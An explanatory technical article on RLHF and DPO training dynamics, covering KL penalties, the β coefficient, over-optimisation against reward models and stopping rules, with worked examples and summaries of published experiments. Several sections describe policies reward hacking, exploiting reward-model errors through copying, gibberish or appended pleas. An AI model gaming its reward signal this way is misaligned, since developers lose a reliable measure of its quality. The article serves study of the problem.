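# Training dynamics and stopping rules in RLHF and direct preference optimisation

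## The two training methods and the quantities used to compare them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are the two main ways of training a language model on human preferences. Both use data consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a judgement of which response is better. In RLHF, engineers first fit a separate model, called the reward model, to those judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO omits the reward model and fits the language model's probabilities directly to the judgements.

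In both methods, the quantity being optimised often keeps improving past some point in training while the responses get worse. The standard precaution is to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Practitioners measure that distance as a KL divergence and try to control it with a coefficient, β. The coefficient appears in both methods because a single derivation connects them, but it has a different role in each.

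### From judgements to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Before training on preferences, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary next-word training on example answers. They then keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model, π_ref, and measure how far the policy drifts from it.

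*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors supplied the human data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, reward model training 33,000 and reinforcement learning 31,000. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different labeller would have reversed a fair share of the preferences.

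Turning such labels into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response y_w to response y_l depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model is typically the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with y_w now the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one rejected, the loss is

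−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Only differences enter. Add 10 to the score of every response to some prompt and the loss does not move, so the absolute level of a reward carries no information. (The InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.) This looks like a technicality, but the whole derivation of DPO hangs on it.

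### Reward minus drift

With a reward model in hand, the RLHF objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is an average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces. The second term is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policy and reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

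The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If the policy produces a response 100 times as often as the reference does, each occurrence of that response contributes log 100, or about 4.6, to the average. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Some papers report the divergence per response and others per token (a word or a piece of one), so figures from two papers often cannot be compared.

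*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two reasons for penalising drift from the SFT model. The penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, since the reward model learned from samples of the SFT model or a similar model. It also preserves variety, because a policy trained to maximise reward alone would collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

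Text consists of discrete tokens, so the objective can't be differentiated directly through the sampling step, and training uses reinforcement learning instead. The main algorithms here are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and compared with PPO. In PPO, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts (on-policy data) and the reward model scores them. At each token, the algorithm subtracts from the reward β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward from each point in the text. PPO makes tokens more probable if they led to more reward than estimated, and less probable otherwise. GRPO removes the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the DeepSeekMath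 runs, and rates each by its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, and estimates the divergence from each sampled token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. On average this equals the true divergence and, unlike the plain log ratio, it is never negative on a single sample.

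Both algorithms also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the last round of sampling, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy that generated the latest samples, but it doesn't limit total drift, so the policy can still end up far from the reference after many updates.

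### Over-optimisation with three responses

For any fixed reward, the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for a response is the response's reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The smaller β is, the faster the factor grows with the reward. Z(x) is easy to compute for a toy model with three responses but infeasible for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text.

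Let the responses be A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Their true values, which can't be observed in practice, are 0, 1 and 0.5. The reward model correctly ranks A last, but it scores C too high and so ranks it above B. C is the response that the reference model produces least often and that labellers would have seen least.

When β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. Their sum is 2.793, and dividing each product by this sum gives the second row of the table.

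| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.096 | 0.239 | 0.665 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 1.47 |

The proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises, rises steadily down the table, while the true value climbs from 0.40 to 0.57 and then drops to 0.51. The columns for A and B show why. Early on, C gains probability mostly from A, which raises the true value because C is worth more than A. By β = 0.7 little of A's probability is left, so the proxy reward can rise much further only if probability moves from B, the best response, to C. The true value is highest at a β of about 0.67, where the divergence is 0.63 nats, but nothing in the proxy column indicates this peak.

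This is over-optimisation, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward. They treat it as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Reward hacking" means much the same thing, but emphasises that the policy gains score through the reward model's errors. The damage in this example is mild, because even a policy that always answers C has a true value of 0.5, which is higher than before training. If C had been worth nothing, the same reward model and optimiser would have left the policy with a lower true value than it started with.

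Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, though the curves look alike. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong target. Scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model therefore doesn't protect against over-optimisation. The decline in the example occurs even though every number is exact and there is no sampling error.

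The last column is the most useful for comparing methods. One can also maximise the proxy reward subject to a cap on the divergence, which Aouad and colleagues call a divergence budget (or KL budget), and then compare methods by how much true quality each gains per nat of divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted quality against KL for trained models and found that it rose and then fell, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) also compared algorithms by the reward each reached at a given KL. They steered a model towards positive film reviews in 22 runs with different settings, measuring reward and KL after every 100 steps. They point out that a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily a better result.

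### Turning the optimum into a loss

DPO comes from reading the exact solution backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, ask which reward a given policy would be best for. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

log π\*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward Z(x) is still there. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one and the two copies of β · log Z(x) cancel:

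r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · [log(π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given text. The last step is to put this expression into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training, π, in place of the unknown optimum. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

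The bracketed term is the margin, which measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the margin starts at zero and the loss at log 2, about 0.69. The quantity β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is called the implicit reward because it takes the place of the reward model's score. Training is then classification on a fixed dataset, with no sampling, value model or separate reward model. Other direct preference methods keep the same margin but change the loss function applied to it. IPO replaces −log σ with a squared error, and SLiC replaces it with a hinge loss, which is flat once the scaled margin is large enough.

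In theory, the two methods aim at the same policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, arguing that the equivalence holds only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, which can fail when the reference strongly favours the other response. In the three-response example, the reference gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3, while the reward for B is one point higher. For any β above about 1.96, the optimal policy still gives A more probability than B. This is a real hazard, but it does not obviously separate the methods, because DPO fitted to plentiful Bradley–Terry labels from the same rewards reaches the same formula and therefore the same ranking. The condition seems better read as a warning about poor reference models, whose rankings a large β will preserve under either method.

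Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection in *The Importance of Online Data*. The equivalence requires the implicit reward to be accurate for every possible response, but fitting a dataset can at best make it accurate on the kinds of response the dataset contains. The effect of training on all other responses depends on β and on where the training procedure applies it.

### What β does in each method

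In RLHF, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy generates a response, and the algorithm subtracts β from the reward for every nat by which the response's log-probability under the policy exceeds its log-probability under the reference. If the policy starts to put more probability on a strange response, it will eventually generate that response and incur the penalty.

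In DPO, β instead multiplies the margin inside a loss on fixed preference pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes this change of role. Because the pairs are fixed, DPO training draws no new samples and so does not measure the KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's own samples.

In the toy model, suppose the preference data contain only comparisons between A and B, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 1. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin between B and A is 1, which happens when B is 1.63 times as probable as A. The loss does not depend on C's probability as long as B and A keep their ratio, so a policy that leaves C at 0.2 has the same loss as one that moves it to 0.9. The first policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.10 nats, and the second's is 1.16 nats.

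Song and colleagues base a proof on a similar counterexample, which also has three responses. The reference model gives the third a probability of zero. A DPO policy can fit the rewards of the first two almost perfectly and still put both probabilities slightly too low. The remaining probability then goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. For RLHF, they prove that the KL divergence is at most 2R/β if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty, so its penalty cannot exceed the reward it gains over the reference model. Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the KL divergence under DPO is finite but has no guaranteed limit.

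The same paper tested how much this matters by training models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with DPO plus a KL penalty. The penalty was computed on fresh samples from the policy, which needed no labels. For the smaller model, the penalty reduced the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 nats and raised the win rate (the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the comparison summary) from 42% to 46%. For the larger model, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 nats and the win rate rose from 44% to 50%. Much of the drift under plain DPO therefore did not improve the summaries.

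A smaller β also slows learning, because it weakens the pull on the margin (which is exactly β/2 at the start of training). In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a range of β values and a fixed learning rate. The smallest β produced almost no drift because the model hardly moved, although on the usual reading it should have produced the most. Drift peaked at 0.83 nats per token at an intermediate β of 0.002, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. Above the peak, a larger β did mean less drift, as expected, and the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried in 2023, from 0.05 to 5, are all far above it. Kruzhilov also used plain gradient descent, and the adaptive optimisers in common use hide part of the effect.

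His other finding, which applies more widely, is that runs with almost the same DPO loss can differ greatly in KL divergence and win rate. The loss depends on β and the margin only through their product, so halving β and doubling the margin leaves it unchanged. Two of his runs, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, had almost identical validation losses. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following with a language model as judge, differed by about 14 percentage points. A pair of runs set up the same way on another dataset also had similar losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about ten.

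DPO has no separate scorer to provide a proxy reward, and it was not clear at first whether over-optimisation could happen there. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight drop in win rate late in one of their 2023 runs and asked whether it was an example of over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) then found the same hump for DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The definition of over-optimisation is the same for these methods, except that the falling training loss replaces the rising proxy reward.

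### Penalties, stopping rules and checkpoints

Developers have three ways to avoid the outcome in the last row of the table. One is to penalise drift, either by choosing β before the run or by adding a sampled KL term to DPO, as Song and colleagues did. The penalty affects every update, but it doesn't distinguish helpful drift from harmful drift. In the toy model, it penalises the helpful move from A to C at the same rate as the harmful move from B to C. The right β also depends on how wrong the reward model is, which developers don't know.

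Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged and ends the run sooner. A run with β = 0.25 starts at the policy in the first row of the table and moves toward the one in the last, and it may well pass through policies as good as the one in the third row. Stopping there requires a signal that shows when quality starts to fall, which the proxy reward does not provide. For DPO, the natural candidate is the loss on held-out pairs, but Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, call it unreliable because it only loosely reflects the quality of what the model writes. A cap on KL is easier to enforce, at least when someone samples from the policy and measures KL, but someone still has to choose the cap.

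The remaining option is to let the run finish, save copies of the model along the way (checkpoints), and choose among them afterwards using a better measure, such as human ratings, a stronger judge or a second reward model. This takes extra evaluation work, and the choice is only as good as the measure. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Validation loss was already getting worse after one pass through the data, but the team trained for 16 passes and picked the final model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, because they had found that the extra passes improved both that score and human ratings.

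## First measurements of the decline, in summarisers and assistants from 2019 to 2022

The standard controls on drift come from a few papers OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2019 and 2022. One of them also measured the decline using human judges. Human comparisons are so expensive that later researchers mostly simulated them, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which fits curves to the decline.

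### Keeping the text readable

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, a reward model learned from their picks, and PPO trained the policy for two million episodes, each with one prompt and one response.

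The team took the KL penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. The penalty preserved variety and kept the policy where the reward model was accurate. For the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Another run omitted the penalty. The reward was the score of a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which rated how positive a continuation sounded. The policy reached an average score of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of "positive", and the published samples open with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" whatever the prompt. A second run replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness. The wording varied more, but the output was still gibberish with the same score. Rewarding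 variety was therefore not enough to keep the policy near ordinary English.

A programming error showed that the KL penalty can keep a policy's text natural without keeping it acceptable. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced nonsense, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore optimised the policy for low ratings while keeping its output close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until the run had ended. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any labeller should be able to halt a run, as workers in a Toyota factory can stop the line by pulling a cord.

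### Steering β towards a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary during training:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The first line computes the relative error and cuts it off at 20% in either direction. The second raises β if the policy is too far from the reference model and lowers it if the policy is too close.

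Suppose the target is 6 nats, the current divergence is 9 and β is 0.1. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β becomes 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. At 6.3 nats the error would be 0.05 and β would rise only to 0.1005. No step can change β by more than 2%, so one noisy measurement of the divergence has little effect, and doubling β takes at least 35 steps. But the changes accumulate, because β keeps rising as long as the divergence is above the target.

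The controller lets developers set a KL target directly instead of guessing which β will produce it. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, but for summarisation they used a fixed β instead (0.03 for Reddit posts, 0.1 for news). The formula doesn't account for the quality of the text, so the controller will hold a policy at 10 nats even if its best writing came at 5. Some recent methods depart from the fixed penalty by resetting the reference model or penalising the gradient norm.

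### The summariser that learned to copy

On the style tasks, labellers preferred the trained model to the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The summarisers were trained on 60,000 human labels, and labellers preferred their output to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news.

These figures were too good because the summarisers copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. They copied with some skill, skipping uninformative openings such as "hi" or "okay", but labellers slightly preferred the even cruder method of copying the first three sentences of the text.

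Copying did make summaries more accurate. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found the copying model accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on example summaries. But they thought the human-written summaries were also accurate and captured the message better. They believed labellers favoured copying because they wanted to work fast, and choosing whichever summary copied let them do so.

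Here, unlike in the toy example of over-optimisation, the reward model was largely right about what the labellers preferred, but the labellers were applying the wrong standard. Even a perfect model of their choices would have rewarded copying. The KL penalty was also poorly suited to preventing it, because copied sentences are fluent and the original GPT-2 already copied some of the time.

The team's data collection made the problem harder to catch. They gathered labels throughout the run and retrained the reward model 19 times to keep it up to date with the changing policy. Quality control was too slow for this, and they often discovered bad labelling only after a run had finished. They concluded that it would be better to collect labels in large batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trained.

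### People rate policies at increasing distances

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted that plan with larger models (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters) and focused on Reddit posts. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later used openly available models to reproduce the finding that larger models perform better.

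With better labels, the team could test how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before its scores stopped reflecting human preferences. They took an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and ran PPO against it with a range of β values. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones, and the team checked the results against the preference rate that the reward model predicted.

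Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the actual preference rate fell below the prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues plot the turning point against KL without stating a value for it. They do report that the best summaries had a predicted reward close to that of the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. That makes sense if a reward model is reliable up to about the quality of the best text it has seen. It also suggests a stopping rule that is easy to apply, although one reward model on one dataset is weak evidence for it.

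Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy at 250 nats. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics begins, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It then mentions harm to his fitness and ends with a profane plea for a change of "policy". The phrase "stubbornly postponees" also appears in summaries about a work computer and a landlord with a broken fridge to repair. The researchers note that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

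The pleas at the end may come from a weakness in the reward model. In a separate test, the researchers took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. If the earlier reward model had the same weakness, PPO would have trained the policy to exploit it.

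That earlier reward model's training data also contained little optimised text. The only PPO policy in the data was 1.8 nats from its starting point, and the most heavily optimised policy of any kind was at 3.2 nats. For the final reward model, the team added about 12,000 comparisons involving policies trained against the earlier one. The paper lists the KL divergence per summary for these policies and the two final ones.

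| Policy size | Reward model | β | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | earlier | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.3 billion | earlier | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 1.3 billion | earlier | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| 1.3 billion | final | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| 6.7 billion | final | 0.05 | 14.0 |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL divergence by five, so setting β even modestly too low can use up much of a KL budget. The summaries were limited to about 48 tokens, so the final policies diverged by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token, and the policy at 250 nats diverged by more than 5 nats per token.

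KL did not fully predict quality either. The team also tried best-of-n, in which the starting model writes n summaries and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. At the same average reward, labellers found best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality, although the PPO policies had a higher KL from the starting model. A KL limit chosen for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

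### What the KL penalty does not preserve

OpenAI applied the same method to general instructions in its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a KL coefficient, β, of 0.02, lower than the 0.05 used for the final summarisers. The two values are not directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

Reinforcement learning made the models better at following instructions but worse on several public language benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension. The team countered this by adding a term to the objective:

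E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(text)]

The last average runs over ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, so each update also includes some of the model's original next-word training, with a weight γ of 27.8. This reversed the declines on the two benchmarks the team used for tuning and lowered the reward only slightly. Increasing β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores.

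This may be because the KL penalty is an average over responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. A policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still change on a reading test that resembles none of them. Training on general text acts on a much wider range of inputs.

Anthropic did not need this remedy for its larger models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that small models did worse on most evaluations after RLHF. Models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it did. Size alone probably does not explain the difference between the two companies' results, because OpenAI's largest model was bigger than Anthropic's. The companies also used different benchmarks and training data.

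Before reinforcement learning began, the InstructGPT team chose the supervised model by its reward-model score, even though validation loss was rising. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts the exact words of held-out demonstrations, and a model can get worse at that while writing better answers. Using the reward model to choose was fairly safe at this stage, because picking one of a few checkpoints by average score gives far less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than thousands of PPO updates do.

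### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Early in training, the reward in all the RLHF runs rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

A simple calculation gives the same relation. Suppose that the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), and for a normal distribution this shifts the mean score up by s²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence works out at s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

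gain in reward = s · √(2 · KL)

The first nat of divergence therefore raises reward as much as the next three combined. The calculation also predicts that halving β will quadruple the divergence, which is close to the factor of five in the summarisation runs. The relation is only approximate because real scores are not exactly normal and PPO does not reach the exact optimum.

The reward in this formula is the proxy reward, so the relation cannot show when to stop.

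### A second reward model as a check

Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half at random and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used PPO to optimise a policy against one, the training reward model, and used the other, the held-out reward model, only to score the policy's responses. Their scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave the policy a higher average score than the held-out one did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

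The method works because each reward model makes some errors of its own. Write a response's score as its true quality q plus two kinds of error:

training score = q + b + e₁

held-out score = q + b + e₂

Here b is the error that both models make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors that arise from the particular comparisons in each half. PPO selects for responses with a high training score, and therefore for a large e₁, but not for a large e₂. As training continues, the average e₁ rises while the average e₂ stays roughly constant, so the gap between the scores shows how much of the apparent progress comes from exploiting e₁.

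To use this as a stopping signal, developers would score each checkpoint with both models on the same prompts and measure each score as a gain over the starting policy, since the absolute level of a reward has no meaning on its own. If the training score has risen by 3 and the held-out score by 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives predicted win rates of 95% and 88% against the starting policy. Some of the progress is already illusory, but there is no reason to stop until the held-out score levels off or falls.

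The check leaves each reward model with only half the data, so both are less accurate than a single model trained on all of it, and the policy will probably start to exploit the training model sooner. A limit found this way may therefore be too cautious for a final run that uses all the data. If developers choose among many runs by the held-out score, they also begin to optimise against the held-out model.

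A more serious problem is that b cancels out of the gap between the two reward models' average scores. In the three-response example, if a second reward model also gives response C a score of 2, the two averages rise together and the gap stays at zero even after the true value has started to fall. Following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* includes among the sources of error in RLHF a reward model that overfits its training set and one that cannot represent people's preferences properly. Splitting the data exposes overfitting, but two models of the same design are likely to share the inability to represent preferences.

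Bai and colleagues give an example of an error that a split would probably miss. Someone asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other is a polished explanation that gives the total number of electors as 270 (it is 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (it is 270). The researchers considered the honest reply better, but their reward models strongly preferred the polished one. The researchers suspect this happened because a person had written the polished reply, whereas all the models' training examples came from language models. Both halves of a random split would lack human-written replies.

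Fresh labels can fill such gaps. In the last phase of the project, Anthropic had crowdworkers evaluate newly trained policies about once a week for five weeks and retrained the reward models on the results. But new labels from the same people reflect the same habits. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking, often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, and agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Shared habits in the labels would also have let the copying summariser of 2019 pass the split-data test, because two reward models trained on separate halves of those labels would both have learned to reward copying. Its developers discovered the copying by reading the summaries themselves.

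## How far a model can be pushed against a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues measured the decline for only one reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used simulated labels, which let them repeat the measurement for many reward models and datasets. They found that a formula with two constants describes how quality rises and then falls as KL increases.

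### A simulated labeller

The 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT stood in for human judgement and was called the gold reward model. The team created 100,000 synthetic comparisons by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompt and marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of these for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

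One published example uses a 12-million-parameter proxy to score answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten sampled answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The experiment can measure this kind of error because the gold score falls. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would call this a mistake too, but the experiment counts it as an improvement over the sponge because the gold score defines quality. The researchers say their main limitation is that the setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

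### What best-of-n costs in KL

The team optimised against each proxy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the KL divergence, so it does not need to be estimated from samples.

Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the starting model's output that scores below a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio of the best-of-n policy's probability to the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, log n + (n − 1)·log u, over the responses that best-of-n selects. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, which gives

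KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so sampling 60 times as many responses adds only about 4 nats.

The calculation assumes that the n samples are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses. Best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. At n = 1,000, every response must have a probability far below one in a million. Paragraph-long answers probably meet that condition, but two-word answers to riddles may not.

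### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The team found that these formulas fit the average gold reward:

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but β is the KL coefficient here.) Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down.

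The peak is where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For each method, stopping at a given multiple of the peak d loses a fraction of the peak reward that does not depend on a or b.

| | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | exp(a/b − 1) | a/(2b) |
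| Share of the peak gain at half the peak's KL | 95% | 91% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice the peak's KL | 92% | 83% |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 7.4 times the peak's | 4 times the peak's |

If the curves hold, a stopping rule can be fairly imprecise. A reinforcement-learning run that stops at half the ideal KL loses 5% of the available improvement, and one that continues to double the ideal KL loses 8%. Under both methods, stopping too early loses less of the improvement than stopping too late.

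The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at zero, but alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed a third constant. Proxy scores were harder to model than gold scores. They rose roughly linearly with d, as in Anthropic's assistants, but a straight line did not fit closely enough to predict them. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO as well.

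### Noise alone doesn't produce a decline

The researchers chose the formulas by trial and error, but they offer an explanation for the two terms. Suppose that a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Among responses with a proxy score one point higher, the true quality is higher on average by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

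If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, this comes to 0.8, so a developer would get 80% of the improvement the proxy predicted, however hard they optimised. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overestimate the improvement but can't make quality fall.

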